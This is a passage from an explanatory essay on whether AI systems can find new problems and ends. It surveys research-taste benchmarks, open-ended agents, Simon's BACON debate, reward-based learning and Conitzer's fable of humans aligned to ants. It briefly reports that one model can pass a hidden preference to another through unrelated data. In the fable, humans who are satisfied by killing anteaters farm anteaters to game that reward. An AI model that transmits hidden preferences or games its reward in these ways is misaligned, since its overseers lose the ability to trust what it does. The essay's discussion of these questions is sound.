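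If mathematicians have overlooked an excellent theorem, this kind of test counts a high score for it as a mistake. Gangloff partly avoided this problem by training the measure on an earlier version of the curated lists, then looking at theorems that people added over the next two and a half years. The measure typically ranked these theorems above 87 to 89 percent of those not yet on the lists. But most of them were already part of the standard canon, so people had noticed them and just hadn't listed them yet.

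### Rediscovering general relativity

Researchers can also use past discoveries to test whether a system could make new ones. Hassabis suggested training a system on knowledge up to 1910 and seeing whether it could come up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. He told Manyika that current systems clearly could not.

Researchers have since tried versions of this test. The independent researcher Michael Hla trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900, according to 张. Hla gave it descriptions of observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, as well as Einstein's elevator thought experiment. One of its answers was that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to the idea of the photon. But it mostly failed, and often imitated the language of old physics texts without connecting the phenomena.

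These failures are weak evidence about what a larger model could do. One of Hla's models, *GPT-1905*, has 3.29 billion parameters and was trained on about 40 billion tokens, or fragments of words, which is very small by current standards. There may not be enough surviving text to train a much larger one. It is also hard to keep later information out of the training data. Nick Levine and colleagues tried to train a model only on text from 1930 or earlier, but it could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s, because documents can be misdated.

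The test may also reveal the problem to the model. Physicists had long known that a body's resistance to acceleration is exactly proportional to its weight, but few besides Einstein thought this needed explaining. In his thought experiment, a person in a closed elevator cannot tell whether gravity is pulling them down or the elevator is accelerating upward. A model given this scenario no longer has to notice the coincidence. Neither does a model with a 1910 cutoff, since Einstein published the principle behind the scenario in 1907. A better test of problem finding would use a model with a cutoff before 1907 and ask it what most needed explaining in the physics of its day.

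Zahavy (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues in *LLMs can't jump* that language models are "structurally incapable" of the step Einstein took to reach general relativity. Zahavy distinguishes three kinds of reasoning. Deduction applies a rule to a case, as when we infer from rain that the street will be wet. Induction arrives at the rule by observing many wet streets after rain. Abduction proposes an explanation for something puzzling, such as a burst pipe when one street is wet on a dry day. Zahavy says that AI is good at induction and rapidly mastering deduction, but has no mechanism for abduction. Einstein had too little data to reach the theory by induction, and he could not have deduced its axioms because they were his starting point.

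Mullainathan and colleagues found some experimental evidence for a weaker version of this claim. They trained a model on simulated planets that obeyed Newton's laws, and it produced a different, incorrect law of gravity for each solar system. But one model's failure to find a unifying rule doesn't show that every language model must fail. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis does not refute Zahavy, because it was a deduction from premises that mathematicians already accepted.

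*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) suggests testing systems in artificial worlds with hidden laws. A model could not have read the answer, so leaks would no longer matter. However, a system that knew the designers had put a law there to be found would not have to decide whether anything needed explaining.

### Agents that set their own tasks

Researchers in open-endedness try to build systems that keep producing new things without a final goal. Gangloff cites a 2024 definition by Hughes and colleagues, under which a system is open-ended if its output is both novel and learnable to an observer. Let L(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting what the system will produce at time T after watching it until time t. The definition then requires that:

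- for any time T after t, there is a later time T′ with L(t, T′) > L(t, T), so the output keeps moving beyond what the observer can predict (novelty)
- if t′ is later than t but before T, then L(t′, T) < L(t, T), so watching for longer helps (learnability)

A machine that prints the same picture every day fails the first condition, and random noise fails the second, because watching more of it does not help anyone predict the rest. But a program that produces ever more elaborate wallpaper patterns could satisfy both without producing anything that matters.

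OMNI ("open-endedness via models of human notions of interestingness"), a method from the same period, adds a judgment of what is worth doing. It looks for tasks on which an agent is making progress, then uses a language model to pick out the interesting ones. An agent that has learned to stack two blocks could make progress by stacking three, then four, but the language model might select building a bridge instead. OMNI assumes that language models have absorbed human notions of interestingness from their training data, so its inherited salience is deliberate.

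*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, March 2026) tested whether language models choose goals as people do. It compared 175 people with five models on a game about brewing potions. On each of 144 turns, the player chose one of six potions and then guessed its recipe of two or four ingredients. Nobody rewarded the players for learning the recipes or told them that a test would follow.

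People gradually worked through the potions, choosing correct ingredients on 40 percent of turns while learning and scoring 64 percent on the surprise test. GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B did better than people during the game but worse on the test, because they kept making potions they had already mastered. Gemini 2.5 Pro explored more widely and scored almost perfectly, but its 50 runs resembled each other much more than the 175 people did. Asking models to reason step by step or to act like human participants made only a limited difference.

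Nobody had said that variety mattered, so GPT-5 was not making a mistake when it repeated a successful recipe. The repetition is still informative, because most people looked for something further to learn without being asked. The study is only indirect evidence against OMNI, which asks a model to judge tasks and does not let it play. The study also provided a menu of six goals, so neither the people nor the models had to think of a goal themselves.

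*Is this machine playing?* (Cloos, Norelli and colleagues, October 2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents had no task and no list of options to choose from. Each of the 13 agents, all running Claude Opus 4.7, had its own copy of a simulated island with hills, 12 cubes, a rock and a ring. The agents had 30 hours and could move, jump, and carry or throw objects. Every hour, the researchers reset the island and each agent's working context but kept its saved notes.

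The agents built towers, drew constellations with cubes, and invented versions of basketball and bowling. One set itself the goal of placing a cube on each of the island's 11 mesas, and called this a "Grand Slam". Another reviewed its record of 50 consecutive juggling throws, found that it had been catching the cube before the cube flew, cancelled the record, and tried again under stricter rules.

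The agents also learned things that helped them later. When the researchers assigned four tasks, the experienced agents did better than new ones on most of them. For example, they put an average of 10.3 objects on the island's highest point, compared with 3.5 for the new agents. Six agents discovered that a block flies much higher if thrown during a jump, which the island's designers had not known. When the researchers deleted this discovery from one agent's notes, the agent took 19 minutes to throw a block onto the highest point, up from 60 seconds.

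This resembles the play without a final goal that Silver thought AI systems should be capable of. The researchers chose the island but set no score, and the agents worked out their own activities. In the juggling record, an agent revised how it applied a standard. Neither Ludi nor GAVEL could do this with its measures of a good game.

Still, people supplied much of the direction. The instructions described the agent as curious, easily bored and interested in learning. Basketball and constellations came from human culture, as did the idea that a juggler's throw has to leave the hand. A new end would have been an activity whose point was unfamiliar but which people could come to appreciate. The discovery about throwing is closer to noticing a problem, because an agent saw something odd and investigated it. Nothing on the island mattered to anyone, so there was no way to tell whether an agent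 could separate important oddities from trivial ones.

### Choosing a direction for research

"Research taste" is scientists' term for skill at judging which questions and approaches are worth pursuing. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, tested a small part of it. They showed eight language models the goal and results of the project in each of 19 recent machine learning papers. The models then had to choose between two next steps, one recommended in that paper and one taken from a similar paper. There were 80 pairs, and each model saw every pair in both orders.

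The models chose the authors' direction for 45.0 to 67.5 percent of pairs regardless of which option came first, where random choices would give 25 percent. They chose the alternative regardless of order for 15.0 to 36.2 percent, and for the rest their choice depended on the order. In a small pilot, ten people saw each pair in one order only and chose the authors' direction 61 percent of the time, so that direction was not obvious to people either.

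For 24 of the 80 pairs, at least four models preferred the direction that the authors had not recommended. Trehan and Chopra do not treat the authors' choices as correct, so these directions could be good ideas that the authors missed. The preferences could also reflect a bias that the models share, since the models often favored applying a method on a larger scale or in more settings. Somebody would have to carry out both projects in a pair to find out.

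Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, compared AI with whole research communities. They collected papers published up to the end of 2025 in four areas of AI research and had agents using six language models write over 90,000 proposals from this literature. They then measured how well the proposals matched papers that people published in 2026.

One score compares the literature that proposals and papers cite. The other compares their ideas, which a language model summarizes under headings such as problem, motivation, approach and research plan. A match counts for more if it is rare. If a fraction p of human papers have a match with another human paper under some heading, the weight of that heading is

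w = −log₂ p

For machine learning systems, one of the four areas, p was 0.283 for problems and 0.040 for approaches. The weights are therefore 1.8 and 4.6, so matching a paper's approach counts about two and a half times as much as matching its problem.

Zhong and colleagues used the level of agreement among human papers as the benchmark, because even these seldom match each other closely. The agents reached about 26 percent of this level for citations and 18 percent for ideas. Even when they wrote up to 17 times as many proposals, they remained far below the benchmark.

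The researchers conclude that the agents struggle mainly to turn a known problem into a concrete approach, not to find a direction. Their evidence on directions depends heavily on how much help the agents had. The table shows the variety of tasks and methods in one area, automated research, when an agent using DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote as many proposals as there were human papers.

| Source | Different tasks | Different methods | Combinations of the two |
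|---|---|---|---|
| Human papers | 200 | 268 | 2,871 |
| Agents told only the area | 36 | 103 | 710 |
| Agents shown the most common tasks and methods | 39 | 114 | 847 |
| Agents given a topic | 125 | 191 | 1,734 |
| Agents given a topic and access to each other's work | 192 | 220 | 3,441 |

Agents that chose their own topics covered less than a fifth as many tasks as people did. Agents came close to the human range only when the researchers assigned them topics in proportion to the existing literature and let the agents read each other's work. This suggests that the agents also had serious difficulty choosing a direction.

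### Why agreement with people is not enough

A high score on IdeaTaste would show that agents shared a community's sense of what was important, but not that they could notice what the community had missed. For years, biologists ignored the gene C1orf106 despite its strong link to bowel disease. A proposal to study it then would have matched no papers on the gene, because there were none, and would have scored lower than a proposal on an already fashionable topic.

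The results also show that matching human ideas is different from having good ones. Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas of the six models, but human reviewers gave its proposals the lowest ratings. The two models trained before 2026, including Scout, matched more ideas than the newer models, even though some of the newer ones may have been trained on the papers they were supposed to anticipate.

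An unmatched proposal might be an overlooked opportunity, so Zhong and colleagues asked 11 reviewers to rate 192 papers and proposals without knowing which came from AI. On a scale of expected success from 0 to 100, human papers averaged 71 and AI proposals averaged 50. The gap was 15 points for papers and proposals that matched and 26 points for those with no counterpart. The typical unmatched proposal therefore looked like a weaker idea rather than an overlooked opportunity.

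This evidence is useful, but a few of the unmatched proposals could still be exceptional. Nobody carried out the proposals, and the reviewers came from the same research community that had overlooked these directions. The reviewers also correctly identified 86 percent of the AI proposals as AI-written, which may have affected their ratings.

In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave agents more time to develop their ideas. Their system, Station, has six agents that run experiments, write papers and read each other's work. A supervising agent discourages them from abandoning a direction too early. Every 50 rounds, the agents have to reconsider their work, often from the perspective of a human researcher.

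Du and Chung took the main questions from three recent conference papers, hid the papers' findings and counted how many of those findings the agents rediscovered. Station recovered 62.7 percent, compared with 15.4 percent for OpenAI's Codex and at most 20.6 percent for another research system, AI Scientist-v2. On one of the papers, Station's score fell from 75.8 to 57.9 percent without the supervisor and the periodic reflection. The agents also appear to have made a new finding about how one language model can pass a preference to another through unrelated data.

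People chose the broad question, and the agents could pursue it through many smaller ones, but they were less good at choosing smaller questions that mattered. An author of one of the original papers rated 24 of their proposals that went beyond its findings, and gave 75 percent of them 1 or 2 out of 5. The author said most of these focused on minor details. In another task, the main question was how a network's memory worked, but agents spent much of their time improving the memory, a goal with a clear score. Du and Chung call this the streetlight effect, after the person who searches for lost keys where the light is best.

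One person's ratings are limited evidence, and an author may undervalue questions that lead away from their own paper. The periodic reflection could not have corrected for this, because it prompted agents to consider what human researchers would value. That was more likely to move them toward existing priorities than to help them question those priorities.

### What a test of noticing neglected problems would measure

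Researchers could measure attention to a problem by papers and funding, as Stoeger and colleagues did for genes, but they would have to judge its importance by what happened after somebody worked on it. Citations would be a poor measure of importance, because a proposal might attract them just by becoming famous as an AI's idea.

The system should start with only a broad aim, and researchers would have to count every problem it proposed. A program that lists every little-studied gene will include some important ones, just as a person who buys every lottery ticket will win. A simple score would be

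lift = share of the system's problems that prove important / share of equally neglected problems that prove important

Suppose a system proposes 200 neglected genes and ten of them, or 5 percent, turn out to play a major part in disease. If only 1 percent of other genes with as few papers turn out to be as important, the lift (the ratio of the two rates) is 5. Human experts could make their own selections under the same conditions, which would show whether the system chose better than they did.

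Researchers could run an inexpensive test by training a model on biology up to some date and checking the problems it chooses against later discoveries. Those discoveries might leak into the training data, however, and the test would penalize a system for choosing problems that people still ignore, since nobody knows yet whether they matter. A forward-looking trial would be fairer but slower and more expensive. Laboratories would have to work on both the system's choices and a random sample of equally neglected problems, ideally without knowing which were which.

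Even a high lift would only show that a system was good at finding new problems under an aim supplied by people. A new view of what matters would be harder to test, because it might conflict with the test's measure of importance. The hospital program that began to give weight to long-term illness would score badly on a test that counted only deaths. Researchers would have to record the program's reasons in advance and see whether doctors and patients came to accept them, and some philosophers would say that only the people concerned can decide what matters.

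## Whether finding problems is only another kind of solving them

If a system passed such a test by picking out neglected diseases better than experts could, its admirers would say that it had found problems. A skeptic could answer that people had set it one large problem, to find diseases that deserve more attention, and that it had solved this problem like any other. Psychologists had much the same argument in 1988 about far simpler programs.

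### BACON and the exchange of 1988

Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, and his colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed BACON, a program that looked for laws in tables of measurements. It rederived Kepler's third law from the planets' distances from the Sun and their orbital periods.

Its main rules of thumb were simple. If two quantities rose together, it tried their ratio, and if one rose while the other fell, it tried their product. If a quantity stayed constant, it reported that as a law. The table applies these rules to three imaginary planets, in units that make the first planet's distance D and period P both equal to 1.

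| Quantity | Planet A | Planet B | Planet C | What the rules suggest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1 | 4 | 9 | |
| P | 1 | 8 | 27 | D and P rise together, so try D/P |
| D/P | 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | This falls as D rises, so try the product, D²/P |
| D²/P | 1 | 2 | 3 | This rises as D/P falls, so try the product, D³/P² |
| D³/P² | 1 | 1 | 1 | This is constant, so report a law |

If D³/P² is constant, the period grows as the 3/2 power of the distance, which is Kepler's law.

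Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi, who had run the art school study with Getzels, objected in the journal *New Ideas in Psychology* that this was not what creative scientists do. Liu (1996) summarizes his argument in a comparison of his theory with Simon's. BACON's programmers knew the problem, the useful rules and the solution before the program started. Nobody could have handed Newton the problem of universal gravitation, because in the most important respects it did not yet exist. A discoverer also has to recognize the solution and prove it to other people, which Csikszentmihalyi considered among the hardest parts of creative work. Simon replied, and Csikszentmihalyi answered him in *Solving a Problem is Not Finding a New One*.

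Csikszentmihalyi was right that people gave BACON its problem. They had decided that distance and period belonged in the same table, left out everything else about the planets, and told the program to look for a constant. Simon had never really denied this. In 1962 he, Allen Newell and Cliff Shaw admitted that their programs relied on programmers for significant problems, though they credited one of them, Logic Theorist, with some power to select problems. While trying to prove one theorem, it could conjecture others that would help and try to prove them. But as Liu points out, these were subproblems of a problem people had supplied, whereas Csikszentmihalyi wanted a program that could see an apple fall and wonder about gravity.

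### How Simon found his own problem

Simon's better argument is about how people find problems. In *The Scientist as Problem Solver*, Simon (1987) imagines somebody gathering wildflowers on a mountain who isn't looking for gold but notices some because it is shiny. He suggests that people find new problems in the same way, while trying to solve old ones.

Simon's own example dates from 1935, when he was a student in Chicago and a professor's project led him to study how Milwaukee ran its playgrounds. One part of the city's administration maintained the grounds, another supplied activity leaders, and they argued over how to share the budget. He had learned from economics that the next dollar should bring the same return wherever the city spent it. He saw no sign that anybody thought about the budget this way, and on reflection he could not see how they could, since better leaders and more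 attractive playgrounds had no common measure. So he began to ask how people make decisions when they cannot calculate the best one. The question led to his theory of bounded rationality, and he wrote that he had not needed to find another problem in 52 years.

Simon thought a program could do something similar. He and Deepak Kulkarni had written KEKADA, which simulated the biochemist Hans Krebs's discovery of how the body makes urea. KEKADA formed expectations about experiments, flagged results that violated them as surprising and then looked for an explanation. Simon admitted that nobody had investigated what else KEKADA would need to discover bounded rationality. In *What is a Systematic Method of Scientific Discovery?*, he later complained that people resent this kind of explanation as an assault on a mystery.

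The account is persuasive about where a question comes from, but less so about why one question deserves more work than another. At about the same time, Simon came across another surprise. In any book, about half of the different words occur exactly once, a sixth occur twice and a twelfth occur three times, so the share of words that occur i times is close to

1 / (i × (i + 1))

He found the pattern astonishing, but he compared it to an itch that needed scratching occasionally, and he did not explain it until 1954. Surprise alone cannot explain why one problem remains a sideline while another becomes a life's work.

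*What Understanding Means in AI-Laden Astronomy* (Ting, Curtis-Trudel and Yao, 2026) separates three stages of research: generating an idea, deciding whether to pursue it, and accepting it as knowledge. Simon's surprises belong mainly to the first stage. Ting and colleagues think AI may have its greatest effect on the second, because it changes which projects researchers have the resources to pursue. They quote the philosopher C. S. Peirce, who argued that testing hypotheses takes so many resources that economy would override every other consideration. A program can fairly easily take a project's resource needs into account, but it is harder to say how it should estimate the project's importance.

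Simon had a partial answer in his idea of satisficing, which means accepting a good-enough option when nobody can work out the best one. A scientist or a program could take up the first sufficiently promising problem without ranking the others. But judging whether a problem is good enough still requires a standard, and Simon's had come partly from his teachers.

### The easy and hard problems of science

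*Artificial intelligence for science* (Battleday and Gershman, 2024) gives the modern version of Csikszentmihalyi's position. It calls a scientific problem easy once somebody has specified the inputs, the outputs and a way of scoring the answer, however much engineering the solution takes. AlphaFold's problem was easy in this sense. The hard problem is coming up with the specification. The paper argues that Einstein found something better to optimize than his colleagues did, though he was no better at optimizing.

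Their account of the discovery of oxygen shows how much a specification can contain. In the 18th century, chemists believed that metals gave off a substance called phlogiston when heat turned them into a powder called a calx. STAHLp, a program that Rose and Langley described in 1986, started from two beliefs of the period:

mercury = calx + phlogiston

calx = mercury + a gas

Substituting the first equation into the second gives calx = calx + phlogiston + gas, so phlogiston and the gas together would have to equal nothing. STAHLp detected the contradiction, compared possible repairs and chose the one that affected the fewest other beliefs. It added the gas, which was oxygen, to the mercury in the first equation.

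Battleday and Gershman object that Rose and Langley could write these equations only with hindsight. Chemists in continental Europe did not think that air could combine chemically with other substances, so they would not have put a gas in such an equation. They also had many other observations, including some that suggested metals other than lead did not gain weight when heated. Many also believed that substances could dissipate into nothing, so an equation that failed to balance would not have alarmed them. Lavoisier had to bring gases into chemistry, find ways to measure them and make the balance of weights a test of a theory before there was a problem that STAHLp could have solved.

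This is a strong argument against Simon's programs but a weaker one against his theory, because Lavoisier's steps also look like problem solving. Battleday and Gershman say that science has a clear high-level objective, which is to account for more data. They divide the hard problem into deciding which phenomena a theory should cover and which constraints it has to satisfy, and they note that scientists go back and forth between revising a problem and solving it. Simon could have accepted all this. The disagreement is over their further claim that taste, style and judgments of usefulness help define a problem, and that students have to learn these from an adviser.

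They also write that humans remain the only intelligent system able to solve the hard problem. That described AI in 2024. Agents now propose their own research questions, although they have often picked minor ones in tests of research taste.

Even when people specify the whole problem, the answer can change how they think. In *Strong Novelty Regained*, Champion gives the example of programs that predict where an earthquake's aftershocks will occur. People label the places that had aftershocks, but the labels don't specify how a main shock causes aftershocks, so a program that predicts the locations well may lead scientists to revise their concept of that relationship. Champion's argument shows that the human concepts in a program's design need not limit what people learn from it, but not that the program could have chosen to study earthquakes.

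### Could a reward be enough?

In *Reward is Enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton proposed that an agent could develop all the abilities we associate with intelligence by learning to maximize a reward in a rich environment. One of their examples is a squirrel looking for food, which has to recognize nuts, remember where it buried them and allow for the seasons. The squirrel does not need a separate objective for memory, because remembering where the nuts are helps it eat.

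By the same reasoning, an agent whose reward depended on people's health over many years would learn to look for neglected diseases, because doing so would increase its reward. AlphaZero's learned preference for space is a small precedent.

The proposal is a good reply to anyone who thinks a fixed objective rules out problem finding. But an agent can learn a habit from reward only if the habit is rewarded often enough. KataGo played millions of games without learning to handle large rings of stones. Successful searches for neglected diseases are rarer than such rings, and may take decades to improve anyone's health. The reward also has to reflect the disease, and if it depends on diagnoses in medical records, people whom doctors never diagnose will have no effect on it.

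A possible remedy is to reward the traits that lead scientists to problems. Krenn and Champion (2026), in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, want to turn curiosity, surprise, interest and novelty into objectives that a computer can calculate. Researchers have already rewarded agents for actions whose consequences the agents predicted badly, and these agents learned to play many computer games without using the score.

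Surprise has two standard measures. If x is an observation and h stands for each of the possible explanations, then

surprisal = −log₂ p(x)

Bayesian surprise = Σ p(h given x) × log₂ [p(h given x) / p(h)]

Surprisal measures how unlikely an observation was, and Bayesian surprise measures how much it changes the agent's beliefs. Suppose a hospital's program thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a ward's water is contaminated. It then finds a cluster of infections, which would have an 80 percent chance of occurring with contaminated water and a 5 percent chance with clean water. The cluster had an overall chance of 12.5 percent, so its surprisal is 3 bits. The probability of contamination rises to 64 percent, which gives a Bayesian surprise of about 1.2 bits. The winning number in a raffle with eight tickets also has a surprisal of 3 bits, but its Bayesian surprise is zero because it doesn't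 change the program's beliefs about the water.

A program that sought Bayesian surprise would therefore investigate the water and ignore the raffle, but it might also spend a week on an odd pattern in the hospital's parking receipts. Krenn and Champion accept that Bayesian surprise leaves something out. In one of Krenn's projects, over 100 research leaders rated more than 4,000 AI-generated ideas, and the project's researchers still cannot explain what makes an idea interesting. IBM's Chef Watson, which Krenn and Champion describe as a success for computable creativity, used Bayesian surprise to measure a recipe's novelty, but it relied on data about which flavors people had found pleasant to estimate whether the recipe would taste good.

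Krenn and Champion's program for automating curiosity is ambitious, but they still expect people to keep setting the broadest directions of research, because those decisions depend on ethics and society's needs as well as on science.

### Can anyone reason about ends?

Simon called reason "a gun for hire" in *Reason in Human Affairs* (1983), a view with a long history. Aristotle wrote in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that we deliberate about what contributes to our ends, not about the ends. A doctor, for example, considers how to heal a patient, not whether to. In the 18th century David Hume argued that reason cannot supply us with ends. He held that we can discover by reasoning that the thing we want does not exist, or that our method of getting it will fail, but that the wanting comes from the passions.

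If this is right, people do not find their ultimate ends by reasoning either, so we can hardly fault machines for being unable to.

The philosopher Aurel Kolnai rejected this tradition in his 1962 paper *Deliberation Is of Ends*. He argued that people often deliberate because their ends conflict and they have to work out how much each one matters to them. Someone choosing between a demanding career and more time with their children may already know how to get either.

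In the 1970s, the Oxford philosopher David Wiggins offered a different reading of Aristotle, in which something can contribute to an end by being part of it as well as by causing it. A person who wants an interesting holiday may have no trouble arranging one once they know what would count as interesting. If they settle on walking in the mountains, the walking is what the holiday consists of, and choosing it makes a vague end specific. David Wiggins thought that this takes an ability to notice which features of a situation matter, and that no set of rules can replace that ability.

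Henry Richardson developed the idea in *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends* (1994). On his account, specifying an end means adding details, such as what, when, how and for whom, so that whatever satisfies the specific version also satisfies the original. "Reduce suffering" might become "relieve severe pain in patients who cannot describe it". A specification is reasonable if it makes a person's ends and judgments fit together better. A difficult case can also give the person reason to revise the general end.

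Richardson's test for ends is coherence among many commitments, any of which may change. This partly answers the old question of how anyone could reason about ends without a further end to go by. A language model can easily propose specifications of ends and look for conflicts between them, but it is much harder to tell whether its proposals are good.

### A neglected disease under two objectives

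AlphaZero could never detect, for example, a painful disease that affected 1,000 people in remote villages and that no researcher studied. The program's only input is a board position, so no fact about the disease would change its estimate of who is winning. Giving the program medical knowledge would make little difference, because the disease would still be relevant to its objective only if it somehow affected a game.

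Suppose engineers give a capable system the objective of reducing suffering, along with access to health surveys and research papers. A neglected disease is relevant to that objective, so if the system reports one, the report is a new means to the end that people supplied. If a Go program began to seek out neglected diseases for their own sake, we would say it had acquired a new end. The same behavior can therefore count as a new means or a new end, depending on how broadly people stated the objective.

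Finding a problem can also count as finding a means, which is a difficulty for anyone who argues that AI can find only new means. A doctor who discovers a disease has also found a new means of reducing suffering, and we would still credit her with noticing a neglected problem. If the end is as broad as "do good", nearly everything that reformers and scientists have achieved is a means to it. We would then learn nothing about what a machine can do from being told that it has found only a means.

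The distinction still holds in another form, because a broad end leaves much undecided. For example, the disease (X) might affect 1,000 people, each of whom has 30 days a year of pain that they rate 9 out of 10. A well-studied condition (Y) might affect 50,000 people, each of whom has 10 days a year of discomfort that they rate 1 out of 10.

| Measure of suffering per year | Disease X | Condition Y | Which looks worse |
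|---|---|---|---|
| Days with any pain | 30,000 | 500,000 | Y |
| Days multiplied by the rating | 270,000 | 500,000 | Y |
| Days multiplied by the square of the rating | 2,430,000 | 500,000 | X |
| Days rated 7 or higher | 30,000 | 0 | X |

All four measures are possible readings of "reduce suffering", and a larger survey would not show which is correct. Under the first two, researchers who work on Y and ignore X might have their priorities right. A system can discover that X exists by searching for means. To conclude that people have wrongly neglected X, it also needs a standard for how much severe pain matters compared with mild discomfort, so somebody has to make the end more specific.

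If an engineer picks one of the measures, the system does the rest by optimizing. But the system might give a reason for choosing between them. It could report, for example, that patients who have had both kinds of pain would accept 50 mild days to avoid one severe day. This evidence would help people decide what matters, though it would not prove that the third measure is right, since someone could reply that the patients' preferences are not what counts.

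Ordinary training would not reliably teach a system to find problems well. Unlike a game, the goal "reduce suffering" has no final result that could correct a system's evaluations, so engineers would have to use something measurable, such as doctors' approval. Into the 1980s, surgeons operated on many newborn babies with little or no anesthesia, partly because doctors doubted that newborns felt pain as older patients do. A system trained on those doctors' approval would probably not have flagged the practice as a problem. One trained on babies' heart rates and stress hormones might have, but only if somebody had first decided to count those as signs of suffering.

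### Braverman on what matters to us

Even if a system proposes a good specification, people still have to decide whether to accept it. In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* (2026), Mark Braverman, a professor at Princeton, considers this kind of decision in mathematics after AI proved the generalized Riemann hypothesis and results of similar stature. He says that mathematicians can use AI to explore and evaluate questions, "but a machine cannot decide what matters to *us*". He calls the point categorical, so better AI would not change it.

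Braverman thinks that deciding what matters includes the right to change one's mind. He writes that if someone learned to make gold and its price collapsed the same day, nobody would accuse appraisers of moving the goalposts. Mathematicians may likewise value proofs less, and something else more, once machines can produce proofs easily.

This is convincing as a claim about authority. A friend who can predict my vote perfectly still can't cast it for me, but the friend might tell me something that changes it. Similarly, a machine that has no right to decide what matters to mathematicians might still find a neglected problem that they come to care about. Braverman's claim allows for this, provided that people make the final judgment.

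The claim also suits mathematics better than medicine. Braverman's argument depends on most theorems having no direct practical application, so that their significance comes from the value people assign to them. The pain of newborn babies in surgery mattered before doctors agreed that it did. The doctors who made that decision were not the ones in pain, and a community's right to decide what matters to it gives little protection to anyone it leaves out.

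### Moral problems that nobody has noticed

Surgery on newborns was a moral problem that most of the people involved failed to see, and there may be other unnoticed moral problems today. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, an essay for the research organization Forethought, Bentham's Bulldog estimates a 60 percent chance that people could in principle build AI that discovers the right answers to important moral questions. The greatest difficulty is that there is generally no way to verify the answers.

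One reason for this optimism resembles the argument that reward is enough. Evolution selected our ancestors for reproduction rather than philosophical skill, yet people seem to know some philosophical truths. Engineers could aim directly at philosophical skill, so they might do better than evolution did. This comparison assumes that our moral intuitions are knowledge. If they are mainly habits that helped our ancestors survive, a machine that learns from human writing may only learn those habits.

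The essay describes a plan called the escalating ladder. Philosophers grade AI systems on the quality of their reasoning, engineers use the grades to improve the systems, and the improved systems grade the next generation. This could continue as long as each judge can recognize better philosophy than it can produce. People often can, as when readers recognize a great philosopher's work that they couldn't match. But neglected moral problems are a hard case for the plan, because a concern everybody has overlooked may sound absurd at first. Bentham's Bulldog wants judges to grade reasoning rather than agreement, but allows them to treat a sufficiently wrong answer as evidence of bad reasoning. Under that rule, a surgeon in 1970 might have marked down an essay for concluding that newborns feel pain.

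Bentham's Bulldog has more confidence in a plan by another researcher, Carl Shulman. Engineers would build several superintelligent systems that reason in different ways, for example by giving more or less weight to intuition or simplicity. They would test which system was most accurate on questions with checkable answers, in fields such as mathematics and forecasting, and then ask that system the questions whose answers nobody can check.

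This would weed out bad general habits of reasoning, but it might not separate systems that differ only on values. Suppose two systems each answer 95 percent of the checkable questions correctly, but one gives an animal's pain the same weight as equal pain in a person and the other gives it a tenth of the weight. No result in mathematics or forecasting would show which was right. Bentham's Bulldog acknowledges that moral knowledge may depend on starting with the right intuitions, and suggests trusting answers more when different methods reach them. But agreement is strong evidence only if the systems could have gone wrong independently. If they all learned from the same human writing, they inherited the same sense of what deserves attention and may overlook the same victims.

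A system may not need to settle such questions to be useful. Many neglected moral problems come from combining an accepted principle with a false belief about the facts. Doctors in 1970 agreed that surgeons should not cause patients needless agony, but they wrongly believed that newborns could not feel it. A system could have compared the principle with measurements of newborns' stress and pointed out the conflict. Richardson thinks this kind of incoherence should lead people to make their ends more specific, and people can check the factual part for themselves.

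### How broad an aim can people give?

If narrow objectives make a system miss neglected problems, the obvious remedy is a broader objective, but this becomes difficult when the system is much more intelligent than the people instructing it. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer explains why in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* He imagines that ants have somehow made humans serve them, and tells the story through a series of fictional human memoirs.

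In the first case, the humans build bridges for the ants and spear anteaters. When the ants begin to die in large numbers, the humans carry on with their tasks. They could have developed a theory of infectious disease, but the ants had given them only aims that ants could understand. The humans are in the same position as the Go program in the earlier example of the neglected disease.

The later memoirs loosen the instructions in different ways:

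- Humans who get satisfaction from killing anteaters set up anteater farms, so that they always have more to kill.
- Humans who may only give advice learn about a deadly fungus but cannot explain infection to an ant.
- Humans who may take only actions that ants would recognize steer infected ants away from the colony, but may not use an antifungal drug.
- Humans who have to work out what ants would want if they understood everything appoint a council. After some controversy, it sends ants into space at close to the speed of light.

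The council has the broadest aim and the most freedom to discover neglected problems, but also the least guidance. Conitzer doubts there is even a fact about what ants would want from space travel, since an ant that understood the question would no longer be much like an ant.

The comparison with ants is too pessimistic for a neglected human disease. People can understand a description of a disease that nobody has studied, so a system can report it and let them decide what to do. Conitzer limits his argument to AI as far above us as we are above ants, and he accepts that less extreme systems may need different methods. The difficulty would return if a system found a problem that people had no concepts for, because they could not judge its importance or tell a real discovery from a mistake like the anteater farms.

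Conitzer thinks much then depends on whether there are moral facts. If there are, a superintelligent system might discover that people have neglected something important, much as it might discover a fact about proteins, and it could be right even if nobody agreed. If there are no such facts, the system would have only people's values to go by, and Braverman's claim would extend well beyond mathematics. The system could still find places where those values conflict or rest on false beliefs.
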